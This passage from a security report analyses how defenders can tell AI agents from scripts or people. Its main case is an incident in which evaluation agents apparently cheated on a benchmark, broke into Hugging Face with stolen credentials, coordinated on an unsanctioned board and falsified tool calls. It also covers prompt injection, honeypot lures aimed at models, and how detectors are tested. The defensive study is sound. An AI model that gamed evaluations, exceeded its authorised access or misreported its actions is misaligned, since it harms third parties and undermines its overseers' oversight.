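Hugging Face used language-model agents to analyse the log, and says this took hours instead of days. Commercial models refused the work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator's copy of an attack from a real one, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on its own computers. The evidence was hard to interpret. According to Anzenna, an early automated scan found few stolen secrets because the attacking agents had split, compressed and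 encoded their data. SANS adds that some of the benchmark code looked like rootkits, malware that hides inside an operating system. The analysis also had to separate real damage from decoy activity.

Automated analysis on this scale can introduce errors. METR used AI agents to read much of OpenAI's evidence, and it calls such agents "often-unreliable". The number of clusters is therefore best treated as approximate.

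A third body of evidence was publicly available because the agents stored tools and stolen files in public repositories on Hugging Face. The vendor's monitoring catalogued 544 objects from two of these repositories, uploaded over 8 hours and 36 minutes on 11 and 12 July, or about one a minute. The files included strategy notes and a session transcript from an earlier evaluation of an AI agent, which the intruders had copied from Hugging Face's systems. An investigator who mistook that transcript for a log of the intrusion would have wrongly attributed its commands to the intruders.

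OpenAI's records contain information that Hugging Face could not have worked out from outside. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Some of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls. About 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack, but Hugging Face's timeline refers to the intruder as "the agent".

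The motive was also hard to judge from the effects. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face infers that the agent was trying to cheat on the benchmark and expected to find its models, datasets and reference solutions there. METR agrees about the cheating but thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. Either aim would have led the agents to search mostly the same files.

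### Agent, script or human team

On the busiest day, the reconstruction contains one action every 11 seconds on average. A script can easily go faster, and a few people working in shifts could keep up that rate, so average pace is weak evidence of an agent. The time between a failure and a retry adapted to that failure would be more useful, but the daily totals don't show it.

Most of the 17,600 actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reports, but together they gradually opened a way in. This pattern suggests an agent, because a simple script could produce thousands of failures but would not normally use them to find a new route.

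The variety of actions is also evidence against a simple script. The reconstruction averages 2.8 actions per cluster. If each cluster contains closely related actions, the intruders did many different things, few of them often. In the hours covered by the two repositories, they used four separate remote-control systems and took three independent routes to full control of a host.

According to SC Media's article, a human team would normally spread this work over weeks or months. The comparison is imperfect because human intruders often work slowly to avoid notice. METR's figures also suggest that hundreds of agents were active during those hours, so the group's pace doesn't show how quickly any one agent worked.

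Agents running in parallel sessions leave a distinctive trace when they share what they learn. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Agents in separate evaluations also reproduced a method another agent had found for reading files from Hugging Face's servers. A defender might see a series of short-lived, apparently unconnected machines using the same credentials and continuing one another's work. A script running on many machines would also share credentials, but the machines would usually follow the same steps. A human team could share its discoveries as the agents did.

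Gaps in activity are easy to misread. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine, and the day's total was about half that of 11 July. An outside observer could have thought that people had gone to bed, or that intruders had stopped because they had found what they wanted.

| Observation | Fast script | Human team | Agents |
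|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of actions a day | Yes | With scripts or many people | Yes |
| New attempts that take account of errors | Only for errors the programmer expected | Yes | Often |
| Many different lines of work at once | Rarely | Only if the team is large | Yes, if many run in parallel |
| The same discovery used across many sessions | If someone updates the script | Yes | If they can communicate |
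| Model-written commentary in recovered files | Only if copied or planted | Only if copied or planted | Sometimes |

Without model-written text, the best evidence for agents is many sessions that each respond sensibly to different errors at the same time. This pattern makes a fixed script unlikely, but it is less useful for ruling out a large human team with good tools, because the defender's telemetry doesn't show how many people were involved. Particular techniques are also weak evidence. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the novelty was the operator's speed and autonomy rather than its techniques, and according to Tech Trenches, Hugging Face thinks a capable human could have found the same flaws.

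A smaller case from May 2026 shows how little evidence there can be. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* reports that the security company Sysdig described an intrusion as "AI-agent-led". The intruder broke into a programming notebook on a public server, took two cloud credentials, used them through 11 network addresses, and copied a database in under an hour. A well-prepared person could have done this as well as an agent, and any script can send its traffic through a pool of addresses.

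Some attacks involve both people and agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a campaign against about thirty organisations that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Agents carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of it, and people directed the rest. As the model's provider, Anthropic could see more of the campaign than any one victim could. A victim may most need to know which actions a model chose, but can seldom tell from behaviour alone.

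Recognising an agent also does not establish how much harm it intended. A Hugging Face investigator told Fortune that the agent had made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which asks the service to simulate the change without making it. He took this as a sign of caution. However, according to SC Media's article, the set of tools was far broader than the search for benchmark material required, and nothing in the files distinguished it from the toolkit of an intruder with wider aims. The access was unauthorised whatever the agent intended.

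### When software names itself

Instead of guessing, a website can ask agents to identify themselves, but a declared name can mislead in two ways. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* reported both in autumn 2026, using traffic data from the security company Cequence.

In one week of October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits that used the name of a popular consumer AI agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and returned errors. The visits came from a credential-stuffing operation, which tries stolen pairs of usernames and passwords in bulk. They outnumbered all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week by about three to two. Relying on the name would have let an attacker in as an agent and badly inflated any count of agents.

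The day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, new automated traffic began to reach a large telecom carrier's sites. Within three weeks it had grown from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The software signed in, passed multi-factor authentication, read bills and put devices in shopping carts, but it presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

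This traffic stood out after a browser update because the share of it using the new version rose from almost nothing to about 98% in roughly 48 hours, while the carrier's customers took about two weeks to switch. The jump suggests that one operator was updating a large group of browsers. A company that runs scripted browsers could update them just as quickly, so the jump doesn't show that a model was choosing the actions. The link to an agent also depends on the launch date and the variety of the software's actions.

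Cequence classed more than 270,000 of these transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring. Cequence advises judging sessions by what they do. Visits that only try to sign in, and always fail, are abuse regardless of how the client is labelled. This test works well for deciding what to block, but it does little to show whether a model is involved.

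### Agent identifiers

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose several measures in their May 2026 report that would give defenders better signals. One argument for them is that an agent that fails and tries again gives the defender another chance to notice. If each action has an independent probability *p* of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each action has a one-in-a-thousand chance (*p*) of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert is 63% after 1,000 actions and over 99% after 5,000. Real actions aren't independent, and an agent may find a route that never raises an alert. Someone also has to act on the alert, which didn't happen quickly enough at Hugging Face or OpenAI.

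One proposal is to give agents lasting identifiers, attached to their traffic, that the receiving system can verify cryptographically. Operators of critical infrastructure would log these identifiers whenever an agent connected. Unlike the name in the Cequence case, a verifiable identifier can't be forged just by copying text, so the credential-stuffing operation could not easily have posed as the consumer agent. Investigators could also use the identifier to link an agent's records across organisations.

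Identifiers work only for agents that present them. An attacker can leave the identifier out, as the telecom carrier's visitor in effect did by presenting itself as a browser, or steal one from a legitimate agent. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with other people's credentials, and an identifier scheme could have stopped them only if those credentials did not work without an identifier. Identifiers are therefore likely to help mainly indirectly, by leaving defenders less unexplained automated traffic to examine if most legitimate agents identify themselves.

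That benefit depends on wide adoption. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to require or reward identifiers in critical infrastructure, and they urge agreement on common standards before incompatible ones are established. A valid identifier would show which agent was acting, but not whether its user had authorised a particular action.

### Decoy systems

A honeypot is a decoy that looks like a real system, account or credential. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any contact with it deserves attention. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose honeypots designed to attract autonomous attackers, to detect them and learn how they behave. SANS recommends fake identities, credentials, package registries and clusters, arguing that agents can't easily distinguish them from real ones.

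A planted credential could also have linked the parallel sessions at Hugging Face. If the public dataset had contained a fifteenth credential that worked nowhere and existed nowhere else, and the agent had posted it on the message board with the others, investigators could have traced every later attempt to use it to that dataset, whichever machine made the attempt.

The same communication weakens the method, because an agent that recognised the decoy could have warned hundreds of others. Contact with a decoy also shows only unauthorised access, since a human or a script can pick up a planted credential too. To single out a model, the decoy would need to contain something that only a model is likely to respond to, such as a written instruction hidden in a file. A response within seconds would be good evidence of an agent, but a lack of response would prove little, because models can ignore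 such instructions.

SANS's claim about agents and decoys is based on argument and needs to be tested. A useful trial would put agents, scripts and human testers on the same network and record how often and how soon each touched the decoys. Mittelsteadt and colleagues ask honeypot operators to start collecting data on agents, and they call for public funding of research into honeypot design.

### Shared alerts

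Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose a standard format for alerts about agents, and an international exchange where model providers, cloud companies and others could pool them. They propose this because an attacker can split the work between providers so that none sees enough of it to recognise the attack. They cite a study in which Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus together succeeded in generating malicious code 43% of the time, compared with 3% when the models worked separately. They also cite a campaign against the Mexican government that used both Claude Code and GPT-4.1.

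The Hugging Face case suggests that a shared alert should list fingerprints of the abused credentials, along with times and network addresses. OpenAI made the connection through credentials, so such an alert on 13 July might have saved several days, because OpenAI could have searched its agents' records for the same values. Fingerprints would let companies compare credentials without sending the real ones to everyone on the exchange.

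An exchange can't help with records that nobody keeps or searches. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on private computers, no provider has a record of the model calls, so the alerts can only combine what different victims observed. Too many alerts could also repeat the problem inside both companies, where the warning existed but the people who could have stopped the agents didn't receive it or didn't understand its importance.

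## False alarms, and how to test a detector

Ordinary work by coding agents adds to the alerts that security staff have to read. In the same week of Windows records from June 2026 as the Codex and Cursor cases, Sophos counted the machines where an agent's activity triggered a blocking rule. Credential access made up 56.2% of the total. Execution, which covers suspicious commands and programs, made up 28.8%, and the next largest category made up 4.1%.

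Hits were distributed differently for the rules that record activity without blocking it. Evasion of security tools made up 38.5% of these hits, and command and control, the channel an intruder uses to direct a compromised machine, made up 34.0%. Sophos attributes this to agents making network calls, starting child processes and writing commands that resemble an attacker's.

### The browser-credential example

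One rule produced 42.6% of the credential-access hits. It detects a process that decrypts a browser's saved credentials with the Data Protection API (DPAPI), the Windows tool for encrypting a user's secrets. Sophos traced one example to GStack, a package of skills for coding agents, whose `/browse` skill lets an agent control a browser. Claude Code started the skill from bash. Bash started `browse.exe`, which started `node.exe`, which ran a PowerShell command that read encrypted data from its input, decrypted it with the current user's rights and printed the result.

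A password stealer running under the same account could make the same DPAPI call. Sophos considers the GStack activity almost certainly harmless, because the agent was automating a browser session, but thinks the rule correctly blocked it.

Another example is harder to judge because Sophos doesn't report what the user had asked for. Claude Code closed the user's browser and ran a Python script that read the browser's credential store. It also ran `cmdkey /list`, which lists the credentials saved in Windows. The agent was using the option that skips permission prompts, so nobody had approved the individual commands. Sophos says this activity would be enough to get one of its analysts on a call.

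### What the percentages leave out

The 56.2% is a share of the hits, so it doesn't show how often agents trigger alerts. It would be the same whether 100 of 150 machines running agents had hits, or 100 of 200,000. Sophos doesn't publish the number of machines or agent sessions, and counting by machine doesn't show whether an agent triggered a rule once or every hour.

The figures also don't show what share of sessions were malicious. Sophos describes selected cases, most of which look harmless, and calls the data a "first-pass, short signal dump". The Hacker News, a security news site, adds that the records come from one vendor's customers and aren't a census of the industry.

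Some attackers use AI without leaving evidence of it, so better records of agent activity would not fully reveal the rate of harmful sessions. Sophos' *AI security report 2026* (2026) says AI assistance is invisible in the telemetry of many incidents and is probably more common than any vendor can prove. Anyone estimating how many alerts will be correct therefore has to assume a rate of harmful sessions.

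### Exempting agents or keeping every rule

A company could stop the GStack alerts by exempting every process descended from `claude.exe` from the rule. The exemption would also hide a prompt injection that made Claude Code steal the same credentials. If the rule checked only the program's name, an intruder could get the exemption by naming a malicious program `claude.exe`.

Exemptions also tend to stay in place. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. The rules' maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later, and they lasted at least as long when the rule was the collection's only protection against an attack technique. Among exclusions based on a file's path, 64.1% would apply to any unprivileged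 program that used the right filename. Companies may manage their own rules more carefully, but an exemption for a coding agent could easily outlast the behavior that prompted it.

Letting every rule raise alerts can leave analysts with far more alerts than attacks. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or roughly two to 13 a day, corresponded to real attacks. Another 49% correctly matched the rule but had a legitimate business explanation. Agents that decrypt credentials for browser automation would add to these legitimate matches.

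### Agent ancestry as context

A better approach is to attach the agent's identity to an alert without letting it cancel the alert, and to reserve urgent alerts for outcomes that matter whoever caused them. The Hacker News suggests narrowing execution rules by the agent's parent process, its working folder or the reputation of a download site, while leaving the credential rules alone. For activity below a known agent, the policy could look like this:

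| Activity | Response |
|---|---|
| Oddly formatted PowerShell in the project folder | Log it |
| Repeated download attempts from python.org with `certutil` | Block them and log one entry for the group |
| Decryption of browser credentials | Block it and alert, with the agent's session attached |
| A secret sent to an unfamiliar host | Alert urgently |
| A new startup file, LaunchAgent or cron entry | Alert, with a copy of the file |

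An analyst who knows the ancestry knows to open the agent's session log and contact its user. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ recommends examining what happened before and after an attempted access, and whether the attempt fits the agent's role. In the GStack case, the analyst would check whether the user had asked for a browsing task and where the decrypted data went next.

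An outcome can still be ambiguous, as with the LaunchAgents on the Mac that Elastic investigated, or appear late, as in the one kind of attack that AgentSpy's rules missed. In the AgentSpy test, Bühler and colleagues ran each of five tasks five times with a malicious instruction and five times without it. They left the malicious script in place in the control runs, so a detector could not succeed just by finding the file.

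The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of these. All four misses involved a script that added an attacker's repository to the project's Git settings. The script changed only a file the agent was allowed to edit and sent nothing over the network. The harm would have come later, when someone pushed code to that repository.

### The base-rate problem

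Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if harmful sessions are rare. Assume that one session in 10,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions:

- 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 90 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.
- Of the 10,089 alerts, 90 are correct, or 0.9%.

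In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct, called precision, is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only ten correct alerts. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless sessions.

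The analysts' workload depends on the number of sessions. A company with 1,000 machines, each running 20 agent sessions a day, would have two harmful sessions and about 200 false alarms a day, or 0.2 false alarms per machine. At ten minutes each, the false alarms would take analysts about 33 hours a day.

AgentSpy's precision in the test was 100%, but the agent carried out an attack in 18 of the 50 runs, a far higher share than any company should expect. AgentSpy raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs, though with so few runs its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). At that rate, if one session in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than one alert in a thousand would be correct.

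### Requiring a second signal

A detector can reduce false alarms by requiring two signals. Suppose the first signal, the decryption of credentials, appears in 90% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones, and the second, a connection to a host the agent has not used before, appears in 80% of harmful sessions and 2% of harmless ones. If the signals are independent within each group, both appear in 72% of harmful sessions and 0.02% of harmless ones.

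They are unlikely to be independent. A browser tool like GStack's may decrypt saved logins and then visit new websites, so one harmless activity produces both signals. If 30% of the harmless sessions with the first signal also have the second, both appear in 0.3% of harmless sessions, 15 times the rate that multiplication suggests. For a million sessions, the results are:

| Condition for an alert | Harmful sessions caught | False alarms | Correct alerts |
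|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both signals, independent | 72 | 200 | 26% |
| Both signals, dependent in harmless sessions | 72 | 3,000 | 2.3% |

A fairly weak dependence is enough to do this. If the two signals have false-alarm rates *f*₁ and *f*₂ and a correlation of *ρ* among harmless sessions, they appear together at a rate of

*f*₁*f*₂ + *ρ*√(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)*f*₂(1 − *f*₂)).

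The example in the table corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2. A company should therefore measure how often both signals appear in the same harmless sessions instead of multiplying their separate rates. It should also expect to miss more attacks, since requiring both signals lowers the detection rate from 90% to 72% in this example.

Combining signals from different layers may help most, because they are more likely to fail on different cases. King and colleagues compared ten detectors that used system-call records, application records such as the prompt and transcript, or both. Using both generally worked better than using either alone, and each layer did poorly on some kinds of attack that the other could detect.

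### Datasets of agent sessions

King and colleagues ran their comparison on Agent Cross-Layer Evidence (ACE), a collection of 4,047 agent sessions described in September 2026. Each session pairs a system-call trace with the agent's transcript and the list of tools the agent could use. The collection covers 17 kinds of threat, including altered versions of real MCP servers, hidden instructions in files and web pages, and harmful requests from the user. To test the detectors on unfamiliar attacks, the researchers withheld one family of attacks at a time from training.

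The harmless sessions in ACE are realistic enough to be hard to tell from malicious ones. They also start processes, search files and contact outside services, and the typical harmless session matches the typical malicious one on the most informative system-call counts. These counts differ only among the most extreme sessions, roughly the top tenth.

ACE counts a session as malicious only if an automatic check finds the attack's effect in the recorded evidence. An attack that left no recognisable trace would therefore usually count as harmless, and missing it would not lower a detector's score. The problem seems limited, because the trained detectors' scores fell by at most 0.045 when the researchers also counted as malicious the sessions in which the agent had used the poisoned material without a recorded effect. These scores measure how well a detector ranks sessions, with 0.5 equivalent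 to guessing. They do not show how many alerts a company would receive.

A smaller benchmark tests whether a detector can recognise an agent. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built 12 synthetic agents for Windows. Each repeatedly contacted a real or simulated model service, and nearly all also ran commands. For comparison, they used nine harmless workloads. Three of these were "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as agents but contacted an ordinary service, such as Python's package index.

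Two rules based only on processes and connections flagged all three twins, along with a routine `npm install`. Their precision was 0.69 and 0.71, but these figures depend heavily on the choice of workloads. The first rule flagged nine agents and four harmless workloads, so its precision would have been 0.90 without the twins and 0.41 with 12 twins.

Canale and Soulis' own program, Agent Detector, also identifies the remote service. It found all 12 agents in most of its five runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads. That result is probably too favourable, because the developers had corrected the program after earlier versions failed on some of the same cases, and because it scanned each agent within seconds of its start. It found an agent with intermittent connections in only 15 of 40 scans at random moments.

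Synthetic data can also make a detector look useful when it would be unusable on real work. Zavrak cites a classifier, apparently the one in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026), that was trained on 35,000 synthetic traces and wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless ones. One of that paper's examples of malicious activity is reading a password file and sending it to `attacker-server.com`, but real attackers seldom use a domain name that reveals their intent.

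The 261 sessions in Yang and colleagues' Windows collection could be a better source of harmless activity. Six developers produced them over 11 weeks of ordinary work, and nobody created a session for the study. However, raw records are not always available. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) plans to release its detectors' scores but not the original system-call records, which it says are too large. Readers could check the published calculations but not run a new detector on the same sessions.

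These datasets label whole sessions or programs. None of them records which model response caused each action, so they can't be used to check the links that AgentSight and AgentLoupe make.

### A test with known links

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. They want analytical claims to have reference criteria and validation. For links, a tester can create the reference by adding a unique marker to each tool call. With an invented marker, the harness would change the first command for ticket 4812 to:

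```
export MARK=k7q2x9d; grep 203.0.113.40 /var/log/gateway.log
```

The harness privately records that `k7q2x9d` belongs to tool call `t-1`. Every process the shell starts for this command inherits the marker, even if the harness uses one long-lived shell. For a cloud change, the harness can put the marker in a description field. For a scheduled script, the test ticket can specify a filename containing a marker, so the marker reappears when cron runs the script.

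The harness adds the marker after the model's reply arrives, so the detector can't find it in the reply and use it to make the match. The tester should also remove the markers from the records before the detector reads them. A marker should contain only letters and digits, since Yang and colleagues found that some harnesses alter backslashes and other special characters.

The next step is to vary the conditions that make links difficult:

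| Condition | Settings |
|---|---|
| Delay before the action | None; 20 seconds for approval; an hour through cron |
| Parallel sessions | 1; 3; 10 |
| Harness | New process for each command; long-lived shell; code editor |
| Missing log entries | None; 1%; 10% |
| Who acts | Agent; script; human operator |
| Authorisation | Authorised; unauthorised |

The tester should change one condition at a time. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a generator of artificial security logs that separately varies delivery delays, missing entries and lost join keys. When a change adds events, the generator leaves the original events unchanged, so any difference in the detector's results comes from the change. The generator also adds labelled examples of harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as an engineer responding to an urgent fault, so the tester can trace each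 false alarm to a cause.

Scripts and human operators should perform both authorised and unauthorised tasks. If every unauthorised action in the test came from an agent, a detector could score well by flagging all agents. Some scripts should closely resemble the agents, and some people should work on machines where an agent is also running.

The test setup can mislead a detector. Canale and Soulis used a coding agent to run their benchmark, and their detector at first attributed one of the test's MCP servers to that agent. The agent was an ancestor of the server's process, but it was only running the benchmark and was not part of the test. They fixed this by starting each test through a short-lived launcher, so that the coding agent was no longer an ancestor of the test processes. Testers should also start scans at random times, because scans on a fixed schedule may find an agent's connection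 open every time, or closed every time.

### Scoring links and harm separately

A detector may correctly flag a harmful session but attribute the harm to the wrong response. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) explains that a tool-call log records events and their times but not how the events depend on each other. An agent may look up one fact and then act on another, so a rule that relies on the order of events can raise a false alarm.

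The tester therefore needs separate scores for links and for harm, each with its precision and its recall, the share of true cases that the detector finds. With invented results from 2,000 sessions:

| | True cases | Detector's claims | Correct claims | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links from a response to an action | 1,000 | 900 | 810 | 90% | 81% |
| Harmful sessions | 20 | 60 | 18 | 30% | 90% |

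This detector would be useful for reconstructing an incident but would need more work before it could alert staff. Its 30% precision is too optimistic for everyday use, where harmful sessions would be rarer than the 1% in the test. The detector wrongly flagged 42 of 1,980 harmless sessions, or 2.1%. If only one session in 10,000 were harmful, precision would fall to 0.4%. The 90% recall is also uncertain because the test included only 20 harmful sessions, of which the detector caught 18. The 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 99%.

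Evaluations should report precision and recall for links separately for each condition. A detector that finds 95% of immediate commands and none of the scheduled ones could still have high average recall if the test contains few scheduled jobs. Claims that the detector leaves blank should lower its recall but not its precision, so that caution like ExecWeave's isn't mistaken for error.

Measuring a very low false-alarm rate takes many harmless sessions. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* sessions, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is roughly 3/*n*, so supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 sessions. Few laboratories could produce that many realistic sessions, but a large company could collect them in days by running the detector without showing its alerts to users.

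Canale and Soulis propose a silent trial of this kind lasting a few weeks. The company could then compare the number of alerts per machine per day with the time its analysts have. Analysts would also have to investigate a random sample of sessions without alerts. Because harmful sessions are rare, the company would still need planted attacks to estimate recall.
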